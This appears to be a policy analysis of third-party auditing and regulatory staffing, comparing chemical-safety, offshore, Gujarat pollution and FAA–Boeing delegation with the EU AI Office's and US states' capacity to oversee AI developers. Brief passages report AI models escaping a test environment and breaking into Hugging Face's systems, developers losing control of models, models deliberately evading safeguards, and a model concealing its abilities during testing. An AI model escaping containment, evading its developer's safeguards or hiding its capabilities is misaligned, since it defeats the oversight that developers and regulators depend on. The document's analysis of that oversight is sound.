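No site has yet had to comply with the audit requirement, which takes effect on 10 May 2027 (Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*). The EPA may withdraw it before then. The agency first adopted a requirement for outside audits in 2017, dropped it in 2019 and reinstated it in 2024. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in February, would either abolish the requirement or limit it to sites with two reportable accidents within five years. The second option would also end the requirement after ten years, during which the EPA would collect data on whether the audits help. In August, the law firm Spencer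 Fane wrote in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) that the final rule was expected later this year.

Between 2014 and 2023, 757 sites had at least one reportable accident, so the 2024 rule would have required at least 76 outside audits a year. The narrower option, which covers only sites with more than one accident in five years, would have required about 11 to 14 a year, because there were 70 such sites in 2016–2020 and 57 in 2019–2023.

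The EPA argues that many audits under the 2024 rule would be wasted, since 65 percent of the sites that had an accident in 2004–2013 did not have another within ten years. But the other 35 percent did, while only about 7 percent of all RMP sites had an accident in 2014–2023. The two figures cover different decades, and larger sites probably have more accidents, but one accident still seems a good reason to look at a site more closely. The EPA's better argument is that, although it has seen clear benefits from the outside audits it required in enforcement settlements, it has no figures to show that such audits would improve compliance more widely. It also does not know whether there are enough qualified auditors.

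BSEE's rules already require US offshore operators to have an accredited outside firm audit their safety management systems every three years. The operator chooses and pays the firm, and must send BSEE the report and a plan for correcting any faults. BSEE can also order an extra audit at the operator's expense. The Center for Offshore Safety, which the oil industry's trade association set up after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, accredits the firms with BSEE's approval. An audit has to cover at least 15 percent of the operator's installations, so an operator with 20 platforms needs an auditor to visit only three.

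In UK waters, independent verifiers check equipment, not the management system. The operator lists the parts of the installation that prevent or limit a major accident, such as gas detectors, fire pumps and emergency shutdown valves. The verifier, a competent person who has had no responsibility for that equipment, reviews the list, examines and tests the items on it, and records any reservations. The operator appoints and pays the verifier and keeps the records, which HSE inspectors can read. For example, a verifier can time a shutdown valve as it closes and compare the result with the operator's own standard, a test that an HSE specialist can easily repeat.

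| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSM three-yearly audit | Company | Company | Company; OSHA if it inspects |
| RMP audit after an accident (due May 2027) | Company, under EPA criteria | Company | Company and its board; EPA if it inspects |
| US offshore audit | Operator, from accredited firms | Operator | Operator and BSEE |
| UK offshore verification | Operator | Operator | Operator; HSE if it inspects |

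### The auditor's incentive

In all of these arrangements, the company under examination chooses and pays the examiner. Suppose an audit firm has 15 clients and makes a profit of $10,000 a year on each. One client will hire another firm unless the auditor leaves out an embarrassing finding. Refusing costs the audit firm $10,000 a year. Agreeing costs it $150,000 if the regulator finds out and bars it for a year. On money alone, the firm gains by agreeing whenever the regulator has less than a one in 15 chance of finding out.

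A process safety management (PSM) site has roughly a 1 percent chance of a planned federal inspection each year, and OSHA cannot withdraw a lenient auditor's accreditation because it does not accredit auditors. Many auditors would still refuse to understate their findings, out of professional pride or fear of a lawsuit. But a company can get lenient audits without asking for anything improper, by rehiring the auditors who find less. After some years, those auditors will have most of the business.

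### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to hire private auditors to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. The scheme had more safeguards than the EPA's 2024 rule. The regulator certified each audit team every two years and could bar it for false reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees.

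Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have these audits. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose.
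- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

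Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the repeat readings showed that only 41 percent did. Most of the false figures were just below the limit, where they would not attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 84 percent of readings as within the limit, but only 56 percent were.

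Under the new system, the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit fell by about 80 percent, from 29 percent to about 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the change in incentives and not from better firms.

When researchers measured pollution about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others, and water pollution was 0.30 lower. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants. For organic pollution in waste water that received no further treatment, 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams per litre, compared with an average of 191 and a legal limit of 30. A plant could cut its pollution by that much and still break the law,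 and the share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, as one would expect, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. It had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the trial.

A few very high readings at plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme readings, the average reduction falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They believe those readings were genuine, because the same plants had a history of violations.

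The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, since every plant in the new system received all of them. Reported pollution in that group jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the change in pay had its own effect. But no group of plants had the other changes without this one, so this evidence is weaker than the main result. The trial also lasted only two years and paid the auditors' fees with research money. A company that expected the system to be permanent would have had more time to find ways of influencing its assigned auditor.

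### Why management quality is harder to re-check

The repeat readings worked because two teams could measure the same chimney with the same method and compare the numbers. No such number shows whether a refinery manages changes well, and no regulator described so far has tested whether two teams would reach the same judgement. A regulator that paid management auditors for matching a second team would reward agreement even where both teams relied on the same faulty industry guide.

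Regulators would also find it harder to punish a bad audit. An auditor in Gujarat who reported a reading nobody took had plainly lied. But an auditor who accepted Chevron's 2006 decision to replace only a short section of pipe could have said that the company followed its procedure and that engineers may reasonably disagree. A regulator would hesitate to bar a firm over that, so the firm would risk little by being lenient.

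Some parts of a management audit are nearly as easy to check as a pollution reading. A second team can check whether the relief system study exists, whether the auditor really interviewed the night shift, and whether the test records match the equipment. Re-checks can therefore deter invented or careless audits, but will do less to improve an auditor's judgement of whether the safeguards are good enough.

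A regulator could use random assignment and central payment for management audits, because neither depends on measurement. The company could then no longer choose a lenient audit firm. It is unknown whether this would be enough without reliable re-checks. The researchers thought it might not be, because a company could still pay the auditor privately. None of the four arrangements in the table uses random assignment or central payment.

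### The case for delegation

A regulator with few inspectors can learn more from unreformed audits than it would without audits. Under the old system in Gujarat, auditors still reported about 16 percent of readings as over the limit, when the true share was about 44 percent.

Private audit firms can also match industry pay for engineers. A corrosion expert at an audit firm can work at 20 refineries in several states, while one state agency may not have enough work to keep that person busy. The audited companies pay, so cutting the regulator's budget does not reduce the number of audits. Employees may speak more openly to an auditor than to an inspector who can fine the company. Company audits can be accurate, as BP's 2003 audit of Texas City was.

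For decades, the FAA has let employees of aircraft manufacturers check designs on its behalf, and it also defends this practice on grounds of staffing and cost. Its acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that doing all the certification work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. He testified less than three weeks after the second of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which together killed 346 people.

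### Boeing's delegates

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at manufacturers to report to it on certification. Under a 2005 rule, it can instead authorise a company, which then selects and manages the people who do the work. Boeing received this authority in 2009. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked under it, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

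The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing presented it as an extension of an existing system. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail each time it activated from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. FAA engineers did not have a full account of the change.

After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined the aircraft's certification. It concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control function, to judge independently whether Boeing's plan for certifying it was adequate. The panel also doubted that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had enough experienced engineers.

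Delegation weakened the FAA's checks, and it could weaken any regulator's in the same way. The FAA could keep work that looked new or dangerous for its own engineers, but it learned what was new or dangerous mainly from Boeing. An engineer who regularly examines flight controls might have asked what happens when a sensor fails. Engineers who mostly review other people's conclusions have fewer chances to learn to ask that, which gives the agency a reason to delegate even more.

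In a 2016 Boeing survey that a House committee later published, 39 percent of the delegates who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. The delegates were Boeing employees, so their conflict of interest was more direct than that of an outside audit firm. The case is therefore better evidence about what happens to the regulator than about how honest outside auditors are.

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each delegate and provide an FAA adviser. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's managers could still retaliate against delegates through decisions on pay and furloughs.

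In 2019 the FAA also took back from Boeing the job of issuing the airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, in alternate weeks. The FAA could take back this work because it still had people who knew how to inspect a finished aircraft. Taking back the assessment of a new flight control system would have been much harder.

### The staff needed to supervise auditors

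A regulator that relies on auditors has to decide who may audit, read their reports, repeat some of their work and act on what they find. The Gujarat rules provide a basis for estimating how many staff this takes. If outside firms audited all PSM sites every three years and each team could do 15 audits a year, the 2,990 audits a year would need about 199 teams. The regulator would recertify about 100 teams and re-check 20 percent of the audits each year. The hours in the table and the assumption that one site in ten needs a follow-up visit are illustrative.

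| Task | Number a year | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify audit teams | 100 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Read audit reports | 2,990 | 4 | 11,960 |
| Re-check audits on site | 598 | 100 | 59,800 |
| Follow up serious findings | 299 | 50 | 14,950 |
| Total | | | 90,710 |

If each person has 1,000 hours a year for this work, the regulator needs about 91 people. If it did all the audits itself at 100 hours each and made the same follow-up visits, it would need about 314. Delegation would cut the staff needed by roughly 70 percent, but OSHA would still find it hard to hire 91 skilled people. By 2019, at most about 205 of its federal staff could have taken the courses needed to lead a PSM inspection, and they had other work.

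Re-checks take two-thirds of the hours, so a regulator short of staff is likely to cut them first. Re-checking 5 percent of audits instead of 20 percent would reduce the total to about 46 people, but a dishonest firm would be much less likely to be caught. If a team falsifies 30 percent of the 15 audits it does in a year, the regulator has about a 60 percent chance of catching at least one false report when it re-checks 20 percent of audits, and about a 20 percent chance when it re-checks 5 percent. These figures assume that the re-checkers recognise every false report they re-check. If they recognise only half, the 60 percent chance falls to 37 percent. The re-checkers therefore need to be at least as good as the auditors, and the regulator has to compete for them with both the audit firms and the industry.

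A levy on the companies could pay for both the auditors and the re-checks, as the research fund did in Gujarat. It would also let the regulator assign the auditors, because the company would no longer pay them directly.

Delegation saves much less where there are only a few complex sites. California's 14 refineries would have about five audits a year, and re-checking one might take 100 hours. But to judge that audit, the regulator would need specialists in corrosion, relief systems, instruments and human factors, almost the same range it would need to inspect the refineries itself. A state that required audits of AI developers would be in a similar position, because it would oversee only a handful of companies. Specialists who spend 100 hours a year checking other people's audits will also get out of practice, as FAA engineers could when Boeing's delegates did most of the work. The regulator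 can prevent this by having them do some full inspections themselves, which would also show it what a good audit should have found.

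## The European AI Office's capacity to assess AI developers

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises companies supplying general-purpose AI models in the EU. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. The Office oversees far fewer companies than a chemical inspectorate does, but those companies change their products every few months and employ many of the people who understand them.

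The EU's AI Act gives extra duties to developers of the most advanced models, which it calls models with systemic risk because they could cause large-scale harm. These companies must assess and reduce the risks, and they can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed. A company outside the code must still comply with the Act, so the AI Office must assess whatever other evidence that company offers.

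### What the Office must judge

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. A company first writes a framework for managing its risks. For each of the main risks, the framework defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the company's model has not reached, and describes the protections needed at each tier. At least once a year after releasing a model, the company must assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the framework.

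The company also writes a report on each model, similar to a British safety case. The report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and name the conditions under which that justification would fail. It includes the results of all relevant tests and any available reports from outside evaluators. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months.

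An AI company must deliver its report by the time it releases the model, but unlike an offshore operator in Britain, it does not have to wait for the regulator to accept the report. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit a shorter interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days after release. The Office will therefore often assess models that people are already using.

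The commitments on responsibility concern only management. The company must decide who oversees risk, who manages it, who monitors it and who checks that the system works. It can do this by giving oversight to a board committee and monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. Those people need enough staff, money, information and computing power. The company must also promote a healthy risk culture. One suggested sign is an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns.

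Companies must report serious incidents involving their models within a fixed time:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The reporting period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in the incident. Suppose the deadline is five days, an engineer sees signs of a breach on 3 June, and a manager confirms it on 10 June. The report is due on 8 June if the engineer's suspicion was reasonable, and on 15 June otherwise. To decide whether the company was late, the Office has to find out how warnings travel from engineers to managers.

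| Duty | What the Office must decide | Type of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | Are the tiers sensible, and do staff follow the framework? | Mostly management |
| Model tests | Did the tests show what the model can do? | Technical |
| Protections against misuse | Do they hold when someone tries to get round them? | Technical |
| Security | Could an outsider or an employee steal the model? | Technical, but on the company's systems |
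| Decision to release | Does the evidence support it, and who made it? | Both |
| Responsibilities, resources and culture | Can the people in charge of risk change a decision? | Management |
| Incident reports | Were they on time, and did the company find the cause? | Both |

The two types of judgement often apply to the same decision. Suppose a company considers a model too dangerous to release if it completes 50 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and allows a safety margin of 5 points. The model completes 44 percent, so the company releases it. An assessor could repeat the test with better tools. If the model then completed 52 percent, the company's test was too weak. The assessor could also ask when the company chose the margin, which testing the model would never reveal. If the company chose it after seeing the score, the margin did not limit the decision.

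The company must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a software fault spoiled 10 percent of the test runs, five samples would include at least one spoiled run 41 percent of the time. The Office can ask for more samples, and 30 would include a spoiled run 96 percent of the time.

Unlike OSHA's inspectors, the AI Office has little established industry practice to compare companies against. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes far beyond what AI companies currently do. The code also defines best practice as what developers of these models accept among themselves, so that standard could miss the same problems they do.

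### The Office's powers since August 2026

The duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission evaluates a model. The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves), its source code and the computers it runs on. It can demand the same access as the company's employees, and can make the company switch off logging so that it does not see what the evaluators are testing. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal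 proceedings if it finds an apparent breach of the AI Act and a risk of serious damage.

These powers are strong for testing a model but less useful for judging management. The regulation does not provide for interviews with the company's staff, which OSHA inspectors use to discover problems such as a night shift that never received its training. The Office can request the company's records of key decisions and the reasons for them, but those records come from the managers whose decisions it is assessing.

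A whistleblower tool partly fills this gap. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), employees and contractors can report anonymously through a secure inbox and answer the Office's follow-up questions there. But through the tool, the Office can question only people who come forward.

The Office's enforcement powers also have gaps. Its powers over models already on the market before August 2025 start only in August 2027, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. The Act also generally exempts testing before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article that called this a murky area after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

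Despite the exemption, signatories to the code, including OpenAI, agree to manage risks during development as well. But a signatory that failed to report an incident during testing could argue that it had broken a voluntary promise, not the law.

### The first requests for information

The Office first used its new investigatory powers in late August, when it sent requests for information. Accounts differ on the date and on how binding the requests were. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes them as formal and legally binding. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, gives 24 August and reports that they were titled "Simple request for information".

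A request's title matters because, for some AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple" request and risks a fine only if it gives a false or misleading answer. The rules for models don't seem to allow this. Each request under them must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company that ignored one would be taking a considerable risk, whatever its title.

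One set of requests covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office.

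These subjects are a reasonable place to start because a small team can compare several companies' written answers without testing any model. The answers will mostly show whether a company has the required procedures. To learn whether those procedures work, the Office would have to evaluate a model or examine particular decisions in detail.

If the answers are insufficient, the Office can begin an evaluation. It appears not to have gone beyond the requests by early October. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

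### Staff, pay and budget

In early 2024 the Commission expected the Office to need about 100 people, 80 of them from outside the Commission, and did not count on extra money in the EU's 2021–2027 budget (Euronews, 2024). By May it was planning for more than 140 staff at the opening in June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). In December 2024 the German MEP Voss put the number of staff at about 85. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Office had more than 125 staff in about September 2025 and planned to hire 35 more by the end of that year.

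The Office did not reach its 2024 target until 2026. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports the figures Virkkunen gave the European Parliament around June 2026.

| Date | Total staff | Staff on safety or enforcement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 on the AI Act | Voss |
| September 2025 | Over 125 | Not given | Transformer |
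| June 2026 | Over 140 | Over 40 in the safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | 145 | 38 in the safety unit, 34 in regulation and compliance | Soares |

Critics usually quote a lower number. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for active enforcement, says about 35 people work on enforcement. Both seem to be counting roughly the safety unit, without the 34 people in regulation and compliance. The two units together have 72 people, half of the Office's staff.

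The other half works mainly on robotics, innovation policy, health and AI for social purposes, judging by the units listed in data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. These jobs have little to do with assessing developers, so the total of 145 is a poor measure of the Office's capacity to assess them.

The enforcement staff have other duties. Besides the safety of advanced models, the Office handles copyright and documentation for all general-purpose models. It also oversees AI systems that developers build on their own models and those inside very large online platforms. The Office reviews complaints about these systems, helps national authorities and prepares further rules under the Act. According to the OECD, it represents the Commission at the G7, the G20 and international standards bodies. Transformer counted well over 100 responsibilities in all.

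Virkkunen told Parliament that most staff in the 40-person safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Those skills suit the technical rows of the table above, especially security. The other rows require experience auditing a company's management, and the published figures do not show how many staff have it.

The Office has hired good researchers. Its first safety recruit came from the University of Oxford and the research institute RAND, and others came from Google and from Britain's AI Security Institute. But at least two people left for the British institute in 2025.

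Senior posts took much longer to fill. In June 2024 the Office had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (2025) reported nearly a year later that the Office had received "dozens of applications" for the adviser's post but had not filled it. Both posts were still empty in about September 2025. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser in August 2026, as the Office's enforcement powers began.

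Pay is part of the difficulty. The Office's 2025 job advertisements offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million a year. The top advertised salary was at least 88 percent below that, about twice the 46 percent pay gap between California's inspectors and Chevron's refinery staff in 2012. The real difference is smaller for most recruits, because EU staff pay little tax and only some employees at AI companies earn so much.

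The EU's pay scales leave little room to offer more to a particular recruit. Candidates must also be EU citizens, and hiring takes several months, so some accept other jobs in the meantime. Consultants and researchers told Transformer that informal pressure to balance nationalities slows hiring further.

Britain's AI Security Institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, some 90 of them technical, and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts. It started with £100 million, while the AI Office had €46.5 million. The institute doesn't enforce any law, so its staff can concentrate on testing and research. Its growth shows that a government can recruit technical specialists when it relaxes its usual hiring and pay rules.

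The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office's enforcement work in 2027, subject to the EU's budget procedure. If all of them went to the two enforcement units, those units would grow from 72 people to 110.

### Borrowed expertise

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a scientific panel of 60 independent experts on 1 June. The experts serve for two years, and most work in universities. No country may have more than three. They advise on how to evaluate models and which models to class as posing systemic risk, and they can alert the Office to new risks. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, according to the Commission's page on the panel.

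Panel members have other jobs. If, for illustration, each gave the Office ten days a year, the panel would supply 600 days, about as much work as three full-time employees do. The panel is more valuable for its range of expertise, which a unit of 40 people cannot match. Three of its members, Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, helped lead the drafting of the safety chapter. They know the intent behind it, but they may be slower than newcomers to notice its weaknesses.

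The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate models on its behalf. It can select them through an open call, keep a standing list, buy their services under the EU's procurement rules or appoint panel members directly. Because the Commission chooses the evaluator, the developer cannot pick a lenient one, as companies can under most audit rules. The developer can only raise concerns about the expert's independence or qualifications.

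When the Commission checks an expert's independence, it must consider any contract the expert has had with the developer being evaluated, or with another developer, in at least the previous 12 months. Firms that know how to test advanced models probably learned by working for developers. If the Commission excluded all of them, few experienced evaluators would be left, so it will have to decide which contracts are serious enough to compromise independence.

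A developer chooses the evaluators whose reports appear in its model reports, though it must explain its choice. After release, it must also give independent evaluators free access to its most capable models, and it may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. The Office can learn from this work without paying for it, but it does not control what the evaluators test.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre, which organises exchanges between Seveso inspectors, could also help. The Act gives the power to evaluate models to the Commission as a whole, so the centre's scientists should be able to take part without going through the selection process for outside experts. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, already supports the Commission department that includes the Office, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

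Most of this outside help is for testing models. An outside evaluator can measure how well a model writes malicious code, but the regulation's arrangements do not cover assessing a company's risk committee. The Office's own staff will have to do most of that work.

### The dispute over staffing

Voss, who worked on the AI Act in the European Parliament, asked in December 2024 for more than 200 staff to implement the rules. The two enforcement units now have about a third of that number. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item, reports that eight think tanks have asked for an increase from 36 staff to 160 by 2030. If the count of 36 is right, the 38 proposed posts would bring the total to 74, less than half of what the think tanks want.

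In early October 2026 Voss was still complaining that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Other MEPs have criticised the rules more than the staffing. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that, in a committee debate in May, members argued that EU law was inadequate for the security risks of models such as Mythos.

In her reply to Parliament, Virkkunen cited the size of the safety unit, its technical staff and ENISA's support. She added that from August companies would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models. Her reply fairly answers the charge that the Office has no technical capacity. It is less convincing on whether the Office has enough, and the Commission's own request for 38 more people suggests that it does not.

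The Office has few companies to cover. Counting only the seven signatories named above and Meta, the safety unit has nearly five people per company, whereas each of California's chemical inspectors had about 240 sites before the Richmond accident. But each company may release several models a year, with a long report on each, and the Office has to keep up with all of them.

Staff numbers will matter less if officials are reluctant to act on what their specialists find. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price". Most of the leading AI developers are American, so an assessor who finds that one of them manages its risks badly will need superiors willing to accept a political dispute.

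Critics also disagree about where the Office should concentrate its small staff. Touzet wants it to focus on the few companies with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks, but without neglecting biological risks or loss of control. In the Swedish news article *EU blir världens AI-polis* (Dagens PS), Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns against devoting all its resources to cybersecurity and loss of control. She wants enforcement to cover the full range of risks, not just those getting the most news coverage.

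AI Founders expects such a small team to act mainly on complaints. That would suit the rules on labelling chatbots, since anyone can check for a label, but the Office's public complaints tool does not accept complaints about developers' duties for general-purpose models. Only companies that build products on a model can file those, through a separate channel. These companies are well placed to notice missing documentation, but they will rarely know whether the developer's managers overruled its safety staff.

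## The capacity of US states to oversee AI developers

The United States has no federal safety law for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, so some states have written their own. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. California and New York ask frontier developers for documents much like those the European AI Office receives, but the state offices that handle these documents are new or very small.

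### Filing, investigating and assessing in advance

Suppose a developer's published safety framework gives a committee the power to stop a model's release, but for the latest model, the committee met two days after the release.

An office that only files documents could check that the framework covers every subject the law lists, but it would not learn when the committee met. Such an office needs careful administrators and a secure computer system.

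An office that investigates after an incident would probably find out what happened, because it could demand the company's committee minutes once a model had caused harm. It needs lawyers and people who can read technical records. Its investigation comes too late to prevent that incident, though the prospect of being investigated may make other companies more careful.

An office that assesses safety management before anything goes wrong would request the minutes of the committee meetings on a developer's last few releases. It would also ask the committee's members whether they had ever delayed a model and which test results they had seen. This work requires staff who know both auditing and AI. It is the most expensive approach because the office has to examine every company, including the well-run ones.

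### California's frameworks and incident reports

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill stricter than SB 53 and asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 follows their report. In an analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it every year. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the framework must cover internal governance, independent assessments, incident response and the protection of unreleased models against theft. The developer must also comply with its framework, so a state lawyer can act against one that ignores its framework but will have much less to cite against one that follows a weak framework. Chevron's 2006 review raised the same difficulty, since the company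 had carried out the procedure the rule required.

Publishing the frameworks lets researchers and journalists criticise them at no cost to the state. These readers can spot a missing topic or a vague promise, but they cannot see whether the developers' staff keep the promises.

California's Office of Emergency Services, which normally coordinates the response to fires, floods and earthquakes, receives risk summaries and incident reports from AI developers. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, large developers send it confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to it. These include a loss of control over a model that causes injury and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers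 must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or injury.

According to the text of the law on the legal website Counsel Stack, the report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Two paragraphs could meet these requirements without explaining why the safeguards failed.

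The California governor's 2026–27 budget proposed two posts and $618,000 a year for the Office of Emergency Services' work under SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The office has 1,914 posts in all. Legislators had left the office out of their estimates of the bill's cost because they amended the bill late.

Two people should be able to run the reporting channels, which is the task the budget request describes, but they would have little time for anything else. Members of the public can also report incidents. If they sent 2,000 reports a year and each took half an hour to read, reading alone would take 1,000 hours, about a quarter of the two employees' working time. The office could ask for help from the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, which it oversees. Analysts there would probably understand a model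 that attacks outside computers better than one that conceals its abilities during a test.

### California's Attorney General

The Attorney General, who heads the state's Department of Justice, can seek civil penalties from developers that break the law. The same budget proposed eight posts at the department, with $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year afterwards. In March, legislative staff recommended that the subcommittee postpone its decision on both requests.

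| Office | Proposed posts | Proposed budget, 2026–27 | Average per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Services | 2 | $618,000 | $309,000 |
| Department of Justice | 8 | $2.2 million | $275,000 |
| Total | 10 | About $2.8 million | About $282,000 |

The averages include whatever the offices plan to spend on computer systems and overheads, so salaries will be lower. The agenda gives no job titles for the ten posts, so it doesn't show how many are for engineers.

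Another request on the agenda gives an idea of how the department staffs a new area of law. To pursue illegal online gambling, it asked for two lawyers, a legal secretary and money for outside consultants and expert witnesses. It expected them to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At that ratio, eight people could handle roughly three to five cases at once. That seems enough for a handful of developers, but a developer will probably replace the model in question several times before a court decides the case.

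Consultants can explain technical evidence to lawyers once a case exists, but they are less useful for identifying cases, because someone inside the department has to suspect a problem before hiring them. A bill described in the California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025) would address this weakness by requiring the department to maintain its own programme of AI expertise, with a designated team and an annual report to the legislature.

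### California's plans for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on private auditors. Both give the work to the Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's Department of Technology.

SB 813 requires the agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an auditor has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the developer's control. The developer may pay the auditor market rates if the payment does not depend on the audit's result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing auditors for reasons including misleading audit reports and poor cybersecurity.

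The criteria cover testing AI systems in more detail than judging management. They mention risk assessment, metrics and technical staff, but not experience interviewing employees or tracing a decision through a company. The agency could add a criterion for such experience, since the list is a minimum.

Developers do not have to hire one of these auditors, and those that do get only a small benefit in court, where an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill offered much more: a legal presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. That presumption might have led companies to shop for an easy certificate, but without it they have less reason to seek an audit.

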